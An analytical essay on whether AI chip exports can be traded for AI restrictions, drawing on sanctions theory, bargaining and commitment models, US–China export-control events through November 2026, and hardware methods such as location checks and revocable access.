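States often refuse demands that look cheaper than the threatened punishment. Drezner (1999), in *The Sanctions Paradox*, explains this by what they expect to happen later. If a state gives in now, it may be weaker in the next dispute, and its opponent may expect it to give in again. A recipient that looks ahead accepts a restriction only if

C + F ≤ L

where C is the direct cost of the restriction, F is the expected cost in later disputes, and L is the loss from a cut-off. Suppose C is 2 and L is 4. An ally that expects few disputes might put F at 1, and accepts. A rival might put it at 3, and refuses.

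Expecting conflict also makes the supplier more willing to make threats. Drezner (1998) argues in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* that a state expecting frequent disputes will use sanctions even when they are costly to itself, while a state expecting few will threaten them only if they would cost it very little and hurt the target a lot. Rivals therefore threaten each other often and obtain little, while allies seldom make threats but can win large concessions with them. Drezner's statistical tests strongly supported these predictions, and the book adds case studies of Russia's dealings with its newly independent neighbours and American efforts to stop nuclear proliferation on the Korean peninsula.

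F also depends on the restriction. Reporting AI accidents is unlikely to weaken a state in a later dispute, but halting frontier development might weaken it badly, because AI could affect the outcome. So the most demanding AI restrictions are especially hard to extract from a rival by threats, even if the rival needs the chips.

Sanctions seem to have a poor record overall. In the 2007 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and colleagues judged sanctions at least partly successful in 34% of 204 episodes. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), Robert Pape examined the 40 successes that an earlier edition had counted among 115 cases. He accepted only five and attributed 18 of the others to military force.

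These figures mostly describe sanctions that a state imposed, which creates a selection problem. A target that would rather concede than suffer sanctions should concede as soon as it hears the threat. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argues that most successes should therefore come before sanctions begin. Suppose states make 100 threats, 50 targets concede at once, and five of the other 50 concede after suffering sanctions. A researcher who looks only at imposed sanctions finds a success rate of 10%, although 55 of the 100 threats worked.

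Counting threats doesn't entirely remove the problem, because governments choose when to make them and may ask only for things they expect to get. Some targets also comply before anyone threatens them. A Gulf state that keeps Huawei out of its data centres because it expects Washington to object would not appear in data on threats or on imposed sanctions. The low success rate for imposed sanctions is therefore weak evidence that a chip threat would fail, but it does suggest that a supplier is unlikely to gain much once the recipient has refused and the embargo has begun.

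### China's rare-earth controls

In April 2025 China began to require licences for exports of several rare earths, metals used in cars, magnets and chipmaking. Ganglani (2026) reports in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* that the resulting shortages threatened factories in the United States and Europe. In October 2025 China announced much wider controls, covering products with even traces of certain rare earths, according to Bloomberg's *China Formalizes Rare Earth Curbs Suspension After Trade Truce* (2025). President Donald Trump threatened a 100% tariff on Chinese goods.

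Trump and President Xi Jinping then agreed a truce in South Korea. China suspended the October controls for a year, and in exchange the United States promised to roll back a recent expansion of its own export controls, Fortune (2025) reported. The expansion, known as the "Affiliates Rule", had extended American controls to any company at least half owned by one already on a restricted list. Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement* describes a one-year suspension of that rule and notes that the status of the April licences was unclear. China also kept its ban on exporting goods with both civilian and military uses to the American armed forces, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

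China had therefore used rare earths to win a concession on export controls, though Washington gave up only its newest rule and kept its main restrictions on AI chips. Both sides added measures despite the truce. In June 2026 China put export controls on ten American companies, including the rare-earth producer MP Materials. Kok (2026), in *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in 'calibrated' response*, describes these controls as a response to a Pentagon blacklist. China also barred 46 American firms from some government purchasing, according to Seth (2026), in *US-China rare earth clash 2.0*.

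On 9 November 2026 China extended its suspension of the October controls until 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). Washington also extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule, according to *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper. A week later the Commerce Department announced the new limits on chips in Southeast Asia. According to Ganglani, the limits also cover Brazil and require data centre operators to get a licence before offering large amounts of computing power to Chinese clients.

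Rare-earth shipments were still far below their earlier level in late November, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, said Beijing had learned to fulfil its promises step by step. China holds back part of what it has promised, which leaves it something to withdraw if Washington gets tougher. Leaders may extend the truce at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

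Beijing also uses rare earths in talks with Europe. In October 2026 its commerce ministry said it was ready to keep helping with rare-earth licences and hoped Europe would do the same for Chinese buyers of dual-use goods, as Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026) reports.

### When both sides can cut supplies

The participation constraint changes when the recipient can retaliate. Suppose the two states already trade, and compare their payoffs with what they have now. If talks fail and trade stops, the recipient loses L₁ and the supplier loses L₂. If they can settle in money, Nash's solution is for the recipient to concede

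(L₁ − L₂) / 2

A negative number means that the supplier makes the concession.

| If talks fail | Recipient loses | Supplier loses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier stops selling chips | 8 | 2 | Recipient concedes 3 |
| Recipient also limits rare earths | 9 | 7 | Recipient concedes 1 |
| Recipient also stops most rare earths | 9 | 11 | Supplier concedes 1 |

A recipient that retaliates loses slightly more because it gives up its own sales, but it gets better terms as long as the supplier loses more. The deal in South Korea resembles the last row, although both governments had many other interests at stake, including tariffs and soybeans.

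Retaliation works differently if the supplier makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand. It helps the recipient only by making the supplier less likely to carry out its threat. If the supplier is certain to act, the prospect of a trade war just increases the recipient's loss from refusing. If q is the chance that the supplier acts, the recipient accepts a demand only if its loss from complying is at most q × L₁. Suppose q is 90% without rare-earth controls and 30% with them. The largest demand the recipient would accept then falls from 7.2 to 2.7, even though a full trade war would increase its loss from 8 to 9.

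Few other recipients have this kind of protection. The Gulf states, for example, would have to retaliate with oil, investment or military bases. A threat to withhold chips should therefore extract more from them than from China, if they cannot easily buy from Huawei instead.

### Are chips a weak bargaining chip?

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chip controls will largely fail to slow China. Smugglers evade them through third countries. Developers can improve their models with better algorithms, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did when it released a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors. Success in AI also depends increasingly on how quickly companies and the public adopt it, and smaller models can be enough for many uses. Chatham House adds that frequent changes in American policy make it hard for allies to plan.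 It recommends combining chip controls with limits on training and checks on who uses powerful models through the cloud.

There is a good case that the controls still constrain China. Even Chatham House accepts that they limit Chinese companies' computing power. China still has a small share of the world's AI compute, and Huawei cannot yet make up the difference. Smuggled chips amount to only about 4% of the world's total. American companies can use better algorithms too, so greater efficiency doesn't remove the advantage of having more chips. Chinese buyers also pay smugglers and rent capacity abroad, which they would have little reason to do if they could do just as well without these chips.

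*The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head* makes a stronger claim for American leverage. It uses a Stackelberg model, in which one player moves first and the other responds, to show how Washington can force China into costly choices. But it analyses the Biden administration's controls, which came before China restricted rare earths in 2025 and got an American rule suspended.

Much of this dispute is about whether the controls can stop China from building advanced AI, but a threat to cut off chips can work even if they can't. Losing the chips only has to hurt the recipient more than making the concession would. Smuggling and better algorithms reduce that harm, but the evidence on compute suggests that it is still considerable. China's ability to retaliate and its expectation of further conflict are better reasons to doubt that Washington can trade chips for major AI restrictions in China.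 Both reasons are weaker for a friendly state that has no chips of its own.

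## Can the supplier promise to keep supplying?

A friendly state without its own chips is easy to pressure, so it has reason to worry before it signs an agreement. Once the state has built data centres around foreign chips, the supplier can add new demands or stop delivering. Economists use the term *hold-up* for raising one's demands after the other side has come to depend on the relationship.

In the earlier example, the recipient spends 3 on data centres that are worth 13 once full of chips. The chips cost the supplier 2, and each side gains 4 at a price of 6. Suppose the supplier reopens the price after the data centres are built. The recipient cannot get its 3 back, so the two sides bargain over 13 − 2 = 11. Nash's solution gives each side 5.5, at a price of 7.5. The recipient's gain is then only 2.5 after subtracting the 3 it spent on construction.

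A recipient that foresees this may not build at all. If construction costs 6 instead of 3, the project is still worth 13 − 6 − 2 = 5 to the two sides together. But the recipient would spend 6 and then get only 5.5 in the renegotiation, so it doesn't build, and the supplier loses its share of the 5. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal both sides prefer fails because one side will later gain by breaking it and nobody can force that side to comply. The supplier would be better off if it could bind itself to the deal.

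The prospect of future business gives a supplier some reason to keep its word. If it would gain h once by breaking its promise, and would otherwise earn s in every later period, it keeps the promise when

δs / (1 − δ) ≥ h

where δ is its discount factor. With s = 4 and δ = 0.9, the left side is 36, far more than the supplier could gain by reopening the price. But the formula assumes that the recipient would really stop buying after a breach. A recipient with no other source of chips would mostly hurt itself by doing so, and will probably pay the higher price. The supplier's promise is easier to believe if the recipient has a better way to respond.

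### Sharing technology to prevent a race

In the preliminary draft *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a bargain in which a leading state shares some of its technology and a lagging state stops pursuing the most powerful kind. If the leading state stops sharing, the lagging state responds by competing again. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency because the nuclear non-proliferation treaty rests on a similar trade.

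In the model, both states have a stock of ordinary AI knowledge, and the leader starts with more. Each period has four steps:

- Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1.
- A state that does research has a fixed chance of making a discovery. It may also cause an accident, which harms both states.
- A discovery that goes beyond what either state knew may turn out to be transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race. Nobody knows in advance which discovery this will be.
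- If the race continues, the state that is ahead decides how much of its extra knowledge to share. Shared knowledge causes no accidents, because the leader has already tested it.

Each unit of ordinary knowledge is worth α a period. The states split the value of what both know equally, and the leader keeps the full value of what only it knows. Suppose α is 0.9, the leader has 12 units and the laggard has 10. The leader gets 10 × 0.45 + 2 × 0.9 = 6.3 a period, and the laggard gets 10 × 0.45 = 4.5. If the leader shares one unit, it permanently loses 0.45 a period and the laggard gains as much. The first state to reach transformative AI receives τ in every later period, while the other loses κ.

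Without an agreement, the two states usually race. Sometimes the laggard drops out when it falls too far behind, and sometimes both continue until one of them wins.

Under the agreement, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one unit of older knowledge, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final discovery to itself. The deal is enforced by a *grim trigger*, under which a single breach by either side ends cooperation permanently. The leader benefits because it is certain to win, and the laggard benefits because it gets new technology without paying for research. Both also suffer fewer accidents because only the leader experiments.

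### Why the gap matters

A laggard may give up research if it is far enough behind. Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect, which occurs when ordinary AI knowledge is not very valuable. If the knowledge is worth little, a distant laggard stops even though the leader shares nothing. If it is worth somewhat more, the laggard would continue, but the leader may fear accidents enough to keep sharing knowledge however far ahead it is.

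When ordinary knowledge is more valuable still, a large gap leads to a race. In one case Stafford and Trager computed, α is 0.9, the discount factor is 0.95 and research produces a discovery 40% of the time. One period of research lowers the laggard's payoff by 1.25, including the expected harm from accidents. It also raises that payoff by an average of 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18 in every later period, which is worth about 3.4 today. Research is therefore worthwhile even for a laggard with no chance of reaching transformative AI first.

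Whether the two states can agree in this case depends on the gap and on how bad losing is. Winning is worth 1 per period (τ = 1) in both halves of the table.

| Cost of losing, per period | Gap | Laggard | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| κ = 4 | 1 | Breaks the deal | Keeps it | Race |
| κ = 4 | 2 | Keeps it | Keeps it | Agreement |
| κ = 4 | 3 or more | Keeps it | Breaks the deal | Race |
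| κ = 1 | Any | Keeps it | Breaks the deal | Race |

When κ is 4 and the gap is 1, the laggard has too good a chance of overtaking to give up. At a gap of 3, the leader is so likely to win anyway that it prefers to stop sharing. Each unit of knowledge it keeps to itself is worth about 8.6 more to it today than a unit it shares. Only a gap of 2 leaves the laggard close enough to worry the leader but far enough behind to accept the deal. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

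The last row shows that lower stakes can prevent an agreement. With κ at 1, losing is not so bad, so the laggard would give up the race at any gap, and the leader no longer fears a race enough to share anything.

The Goldilocks effect occurs only when discoveries are frequent, each is unlikely to be transformative, the stakes of the race are high and ordinary knowledge is moderately valuable. If ordinary knowledge is too valuable, no gap works. Stafford and Trager derived these conditions partly from numerical computations. The gap of 2 comes from one set of invented values, and with other values several gaps can work.

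### Why payments can fail

The leader could instead pay the laggard not to do research. A single large payment fails because the laggard can take the money and resume its research. Regular payments seem safer, but the laggard learns nothing from them, so it falls further behind with every discovery the leader makes.

Suppose the laggard would give up without being paid once the gap reaches 5. At that point, the leader has no reason to keep paying. At a gap of 4, the laggard knows that one more discovery will end the payments, so it would rather race while it still has a chance. The leader expects this and won't pay at 4 either. The same reasoning applies at 3 and at every smaller gap, so the two never reach a deal.

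Sharing technology avoids this problem because the gap does not grow. The laggard can always threaten to resume racing, and the leader always has the same reason to keep sharing.

Payments can still work if discoveries are rare, because the laggard can then expect many more payments, even at a gap of 4, and may prefer them to a race. Stafford and Trager found some cases in which only payments work and others in which only sharing does. Sharing has the advantage when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably a long way off.

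### When one side cannot check

The analysis so far assumes that each state can see everything the other does. Stafford and Trager also examined a laggard that can do research in secret. It cannot openly use what it finds, and an accident would expose the research, but it might overtake the leader while still receiving the leader's technology. Some agreements fail because the leader expects secret research. Others survive, especially if transformative AI is far away or accidents are likely or damaging, because the laggard then loses more from secret research than it gains.

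In another version, the laggard cannot see when the leader makes a discovery, so the leader promises to share one unit of knowledge on a fixed schedule. This can also work, but the deal can collapse if the leader goes so long without a discovery that it has nothing left to share, because the laggard cannot tell bad luck from cheating. Each version hides only one state's actions, so neither covers a case in which both states' actions are hidden.

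### How far chips resemble knowledge

A chip supplier delivers a product and keeps the knowledge of how to make it. A recipient with plenty of chips can still train models, so for a while deliveries preserve its ability to race. But if it has also given up its own chip industry, it falls further behind in chipmaking every year, and its threat to resume the race becomes less credible. Chips then work more like compensation than shared knowledge. Stafford and Trager mention letting the laggard use a technology without learning how it works as an alternative form of compensation.

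A recipient would therefore have more reason to trust the supplier if the deal restricted dangerous AI models but let the recipient keep developing its own chips. The supplier may not like those terms, since a recipient with its own chips can also leave the deal more easily.

Chips differ from knowledge in other ways that matter for the bargain. Knowledge in the model lasts forever, but chips become outdated within a few years, so a recipient's position weakens after a cut-off. A leader can share knowledge and still use it, but a supplier that exports chips during a shortage leaves fewer for domestic companies that want them.

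Counting chips is much easier than measuring research. Stafford and Trager do not explain how states would define a unit of knowledge, but a chip deal can specify a model, a quantity and a date, so the recipient will at least notice if a delivery doesn't arrive.

The model also leaves out money from sales. Its leader shares technology only to prevent a race, whereas American companies profit from the chips they export. A Gulf state may therefore keep receiving chips even if it could never win a race. But those profits give it little protection against new conditions, because Washington can impose conditions without stopping sales. China is more like the laggard in the model, since it can threaten to compete.

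### The American record, 2022 to 2026

In October 2022, the Biden administration introduced controls that cut China off from high-end chips such as Nvidia's A100, so a Chinese company that had built its systems around the A100 could no longer legally buy more. A year later, it extended the controls to other processors with the same designs, and American firms had to seek licences or sell slower versions, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

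Nvidia designed a chip called the H20 to comply with US export limits. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, had told American firms that they "can, will and should sell AI chips" to China as long as they held back the best ones. The Trump administration stopped H20 exports in April 2025 anyway. It reversed the decision in July after lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and then announced a 15% fee on the sales, Becher reports. A buyer relying on the H20 therefore lost its supply for three months, then faced a seller with a new cost to pass on.

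In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. States outside China had to adjust to it, and companies had until 15 May to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule. But it did not repeal the rule, which left companies to judge how much risk to take, according to Pillsbury.

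The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the press release a year later. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), the GAO concluded that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, and that the department should have submitted the decision to Congress.

Dropping the Diffusion Rule made access easier for many buyers, but easing access for others can hurt a recipient that has already made concessions. Suppose a state had accepted strict security conditions in January to get better access than its neighbours. By May, the neighbours could have expected similar access without those conditions, and the state might have regretted its deal.

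Even Washington's 2025 concessions to China had a time limit. The government suspended the Affiliates Rule when it was only six weeks old, with the suspension lasting until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025), so a buyer could not plan beyond that date.

After meeting Xi in 2025, Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. The bureau, which handles export licences for the Commerce Department, had previously expected to refuse such applications and would now consider each one separately. Exporters had to certify that:

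- sales to China would not delay orders from American customers
- shipments of a chip to China would not exceed half of its American shipments
- an independent American laboratory would test the chips
- the buyer would keep unauthorised users out.

The rule took effect on the day it was published. The bureau cited a 2018 law that lets it make such changes without notice, public comment or delay, so it could tighten the terms just as quickly. The US government also collected a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the country on their way to China.

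Companies sought permission to ship 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the US administration approved 879,000, according to congressional documents cited in *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). But in July a senior commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

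Beijing caused much of the later delay. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending in October. It then said it was no longer shipping them, but gave no reason.

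AsiaOne reports that Beijing restricted the imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. Hold-up theory predicts this behaviour from a recipient that doubts the supplier's promises, although China also has other reasons to favour its own chipmakers. Much of the harm falls on the Chinese companies that wanted the chips.

### The rule of November 2026

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is the clearest case of the United States changing terms for buyers that had already built data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that export rules did not cover selling computing power over the internet, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Data centres in third countries could therefore sell Chinese customers access to chips that those customers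 could not import.

Under the new rule, supplying chips to a data centre requires a licence if the supplier knows that the centre will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power, equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a data centre already exceeding that amount must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue, or it may face restrictions on future chips. The rule also applies when a centre changes how it uses chips it already has, even if its owner had no part in the original purchase. Some shipments already on their way get a 30-day grace period.

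The bureau also made what Morrison Foerster calls contestable claims about whether earlier arrangements with Chinese customers were legal. Operators may therefore have to defend contracts they signed under the old advice.

Buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences for advanced chips, regardless of who their customers are. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the seller reports the transaction, so a Malaysian firm may wait for a licence that a nearby American competitor doesn't need. The public can comment on the rule until January, two months after it took effect. Singapore's government is reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

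Washington had a security reason for this change, not just a bargaining one. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, judged that the five countries posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*), and renting chips to Chinese firms undermined the controls on China. But an operator that had borrowed money to build a data centre for those customers faces much the same loss whatever Washington's motive.

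It is also hard to know whose promise counts in Washington. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) describes divisions within the administration over chip sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule. A recipient that had negotiated only with the Commerce Department might have had little warning of it.

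### Ways to bind the supplier

A treaty would make breaking a promise of supply more embarrassing and damaging. States sometimes keep treaties with their rivals. After the United States and the Soviet Union signed an arms reduction treaty in 1991, each side's deployed nuclear warheads fell to about 6,000, the treaty's limit. But Stafford and Trager argue that without a common authority, strategic circumstances determine which agreements the parties have reason to keep. No court could make the United States ship chips, and a president could probably cite national security to suspend deliveries without formally leaving the treaty.

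Legislation could be more useful against sudden changes. The 2018 law lets the Commerce Department tighten export rules immediately, and Congress could amend it to require several months' notice or to protect deliveries that already have a licence. A new administration could not reverse the amendment with a press release, but a later Congress could repeal it. The amendment would probably include an emergency exception. It would also need quick enforcement, since the GAO took a year to find that the department had bypassed Congress over the Diffusion Rule.

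Multilateral bodies have restrained the United States before. Frieden (2026), in *Comment*, a response to Clayton and colleagues, argues that the institutions America built after the Second World War served as commitment devices. They assured other countries that America would not exploit its position too far, which made it worthwhile for them to take part. But these institutions depend on American support, and Frieden notes that the Trump administration appears to think they no longer serve American interests well enough.

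An international body for chips could guarantee supply only if the United States gave up its right to block exports of foreign-made chips as well as American ones. American controls apply to many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so Taiwan or South Korea could not simply replace a cancelled American shipment.

A recipient can partly protect itself by stockpiling chips. In the example, it would lose 7 if the supplier cut it off after it had built its data centres. If stored chips could keep half the data centres running, it would lose only 3.5, so the supplier could demand no more than that. But stored chips become outdated, and export quotas make it hard to accumulate many. A stockpile also makes it easier for the recipient to break its own promises, so the supplier may refuse to sell it enough chips to build one.

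Penalties for non-delivery deal more directly with the supplier's temptation to reopen the price. In the example, the supplier gains 1.5 by doing so, so it would have no reason to if it would then forfeit a deposit of 2 held by a neutral bank. If it could instead make a final offer, it could raise the price from 6 to 13, so the deposit would have to be at least 7. The hard part is deciding when the supplier should forfeit the deposit. The supplier will usually say that the recipient broke the rules first or that security required the change, and someone both governments trust has to judge whether that is true.

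China can penalise the supplier by withholding rare earths if it breaks its promise, so it doesn't need a judge to do so. A recipient without this option could accept restrictions and pay for chips in stages as the chips arrive, so that it never gives up much more than it has received. This limits its losses on the chips, but it still has to build data centres before it can use them.

The supplier could therefore pay for part of the construction. The earlier project failed because building it cost 6. If the supplier pays half, each side spends 3 and still gets half of the 11 afterwards, for a gain of 2.5. The project then goes ahead even though the supplier has promised nothing about the price.

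American companies that own data centres abroad would also lose money if Washington cut off the chips, so they have a reason to lobby against a cutoff. Huang's lobbying came before both the H20 reversal and the H200 decision. But Huang resigned in November 2026, days before the new rule, and a recipient cannot count on a foreign company to keep persuading its own government.

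## Can the recipient promise to keep the restrictions?

A supplier also has reason to doubt the recipient. The supplier hands over the chips early, while the recipient has to keep the restriction for years, and the chips still work if the recipient stops complying. Delivery therefore strengthens the recipient before anyone knows whether it will comply.

Suppose the original deal, worth 9, comes up for renewal every year. Without it, the recipient could get 3 a year and the supplier would get nothing, so the recipient receives 6 and the supplier 3. Once the recipient owns the chips, it could drop the restriction and get 7 a year. At the next renewal the surplus is only 9 − 7 = 2, and Nash's solution gives the recipient 8 and the supplier 1. The recipient can insist on a looser restriction or cheaper chips without breaking any promise, because it now needs the deal less.

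### When power shifts too fast

States have long faced this problem over land. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, modelled two states that repeatedly divide territory under the threat of war. A state that gains land today is more likely to win a war tomorrow, so it can then demand more. Fearon proved that the other state still won't fight if the states can divide land as finely as they like and a little more land brings only a little more military strength, because it loses land in pieces too small to be worth a war.

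The slices are thinner because land brings power. In Fearon's simplest case, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the land. Suppose both states have a discount factor of 0.9, and the harm a war would do to the threatened state equals one period's benefit from all the territory. The threatened state will then give up 1% of the land at a time, whereas it would give up 10% if land had no effect on the military balance.

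How far this goes depends on how much a state's odds improve when it gains land. If the effect is small, the two states usually reach a stable and fairly equal division. If it is large, the bigger state gradually absorbs most or all of the smaller one. Chip deals may follow the same pattern. If each shipment adds less to the recipient's bargaining strength than the last, the terms should stabilise, but if each one helps the recipient build AI that strengthens it further, the terms may keep moving in its favour.

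In Fearon's model, war can start when a small concession suddenly makes the state that receives it much stronger, as when a state gains the far bank of a river. A shipment that gives the recipient just enough chips to train a frontier model might have a similar effect.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition for when a shift is too large and fast to bargain away. Two parties divide a stream of benefits, and each can secure a certain amount for itself by force or some other wasteful step. If party 1 is growing stronger, bargaining breaks down when

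δM₁(t + 1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

B is the value today of all present and future benefits. M₁(t) and M₂(t) are what each party can secure by acting in period t, and δ is their discount factor. The left side measures how far power shifts in one period, and the right side is the surplus from reaching an agreement.

In a chip deal, refusing to sell can take the place of going to war. Suppose the supplier could get 4 a year by refusing for good, because it can sell the chips elsewhere and the recipient's models stay weak. With a discount factor of 0.9, a yearly payoff that lasts forever is worth ten times its yearly amount. B is therefore 90, the supplier can secure 40, and the recipient can secure 30 before delivery and 70 afterwards. The shift, 0.9 × 70 − 30 = 33, exceeds the surplus, 90 − (40 + 30) = 20, so the supplier refuses.

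Both states lose by this, since they get 7 a year between them instead of 9. But the recipient can't fix it with a promise. Even if it gave the supplier all 9 in the first year, it would later insist on at least 7 a year, leaving the supplier with at most 2. Such a deal is worth at most 27 to the supplier today, compared with 40 from refusing.

A rich recipient might solve the problem by paying another 13 in advance. Powell's model rules this out because the parties can divide only the current period's benefits. Advance payment works for money but not for restrictions, because nobody can comply with ten years of a restriction up front.

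The short useful life of chips also makes a deal easier to reach. If the delivered chips raise the recipient's fallback to 7 for only four years, after which it returns to 3, the recipient can secure about 44 instead of 70. The shift is about 9, below the surplus of 20, so a deal is possible again. A supplier therefore risks more by delivering chips to a state that could soon replace them itself.

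Powell also found that sudden jumps are less dangerous than they are in Fearon's model. In that model, very patient states may fight over a jump of any size, because the one-time losses from a war are trivial compared with an endless future. If war instead destroys a fixed share of all benefits, say 20%, it becomes certain only if the jump raises a state's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points.

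Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, objects that states can often prevent such shifts by negotiating over the sources of power themselves, as Washington and Moscow did over the Soviet missiles in Cuba. In Chadefaux's basic model, two states that can do this never fight, however large or fast the shift would have been. The proof assumes that weapons are useful only for fighting, so a state loses nothing else by giving them up. Chips are harder to give up because the recipient also wants them for its hospitals and companies. The supplier can partly separate these uses from the power that chips bring by granting *revocable access*, meaning access to chips that the supplier can later end.

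### Ways to keep access revocable

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 methods of controlling compute by how close they are to practical use. Five arrangements matter most for this kind of deal.

| Arrangement | What the supplier can withhold | Readiness in 2026 | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instalments | The next shipment | Ready, through export licences | Unequal treatment and uncertain supply |
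| Rented cloud capacity | The customer's account | In wide use | Foreign control over data and services |
| Local data centres run by the supplier's firms | The operator's services | In wide use | A local building under foreign authority |
| Location checks | Future shipments, if chips have moved | Close to ready | Possible spying |
| Renewable chip licences | The chip's performance | Needs more research | A foreign off-switch |

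**Instalments** keep each shift in power small. Even if chips never became outdated, a first shipment that raised the recipient's fallback from 3 to 4 would shift power by only 6 in Powell's formula. But repeated shipments could raise the recipient's fallback to 5. Together with the supplier's fallback of 4, that would equal the full value of the deal, and the supplier would have no reason to continue. Because chips do become outdated, the supplier can avoid this by sending new ones only about as fast as the old ones lose their value.

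The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have rationed chips more simply. It capped many countries, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, at the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s each between 2025 and 2027, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025). A cap limits how strong a recipient can become, but it rewards good behaviour only if the supplier is willing to raise it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) warns that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could resent limits on their access, and that critics may see an unfair division between states that are allowed a dangerous capability and those that aren't.

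With **rented cloud capacity**, the recipient keeps none of the supplier's hardware if it breaks the deal. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are commercially available to rent. The supplier has less control if the recipient can switch to a cloud company in another country or already has its own chips.

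Many governments dislike depending on foreign cloud providers. Richardson and colleagues note that India's data centre policy and the European Commission's AI plan both treat domestic data centres as important for sovereignty. American and Chinese laws can also require companies to hand over data they store abroad, so a government that rents compute may worry about others reading its data as well as cutting off its access.

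**Data centres run by the supplier's firms** can be on the recipient's territory. The recipient could seize them, so the supplier's control is less secure than over data centres at home. Competition between operators weakens that control further. Richardson and colleagues found 26 countries with only American operators, eight with only Chinese operators and five with both. Saudi Arabia is one of the five, so it may find it easier than most countries to replace an American operator that leaves.

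**Location checks** can use the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted server sends a coded message to a chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that setting up and running several dozen such servers would cost under $1 million over several years. Dorsey (2026) reports in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated the method on H100s. Tavenner reports that researchers at Georgetown University's CSET compared five kinds of location check and judged only signal timing and physical inspection reliable enough. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspection never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing did.

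The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require exporters to use location checks or another approved method. The main industry association called the bill's demands "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Nvidia privately told one of the bill's sponsors that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Congress may include the bill in the annual defence act, whose final text should appear in December. The version a House committee passed in March gives the government up to a year to impose the requirement, according to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026).

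A location check cannot stop a chip from working or show who is using it over the internet. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China.

Recipients may also suspect that a tracking function does more than the seller admits. In July 2025, soon after Washington allowed H20 sales again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors in the chip (hidden ways to track it or shut it down). Nvidia denied that there were any. *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's defence of the bill of that name, quotes Nvidia as wanting "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware". The bill's text says that it does not require kill switches.

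American authorities had, however, secretly put trackers in some chip shipments they thought smugglers might divert to China, according to Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*. The trackers were a police tactic and did not involve Nvidia's chip designs, but a foreign buyer may not find that distinction reassuring. Beijing later restricted H20 imports, though its wish to promote Chinese chips gave it another reason.

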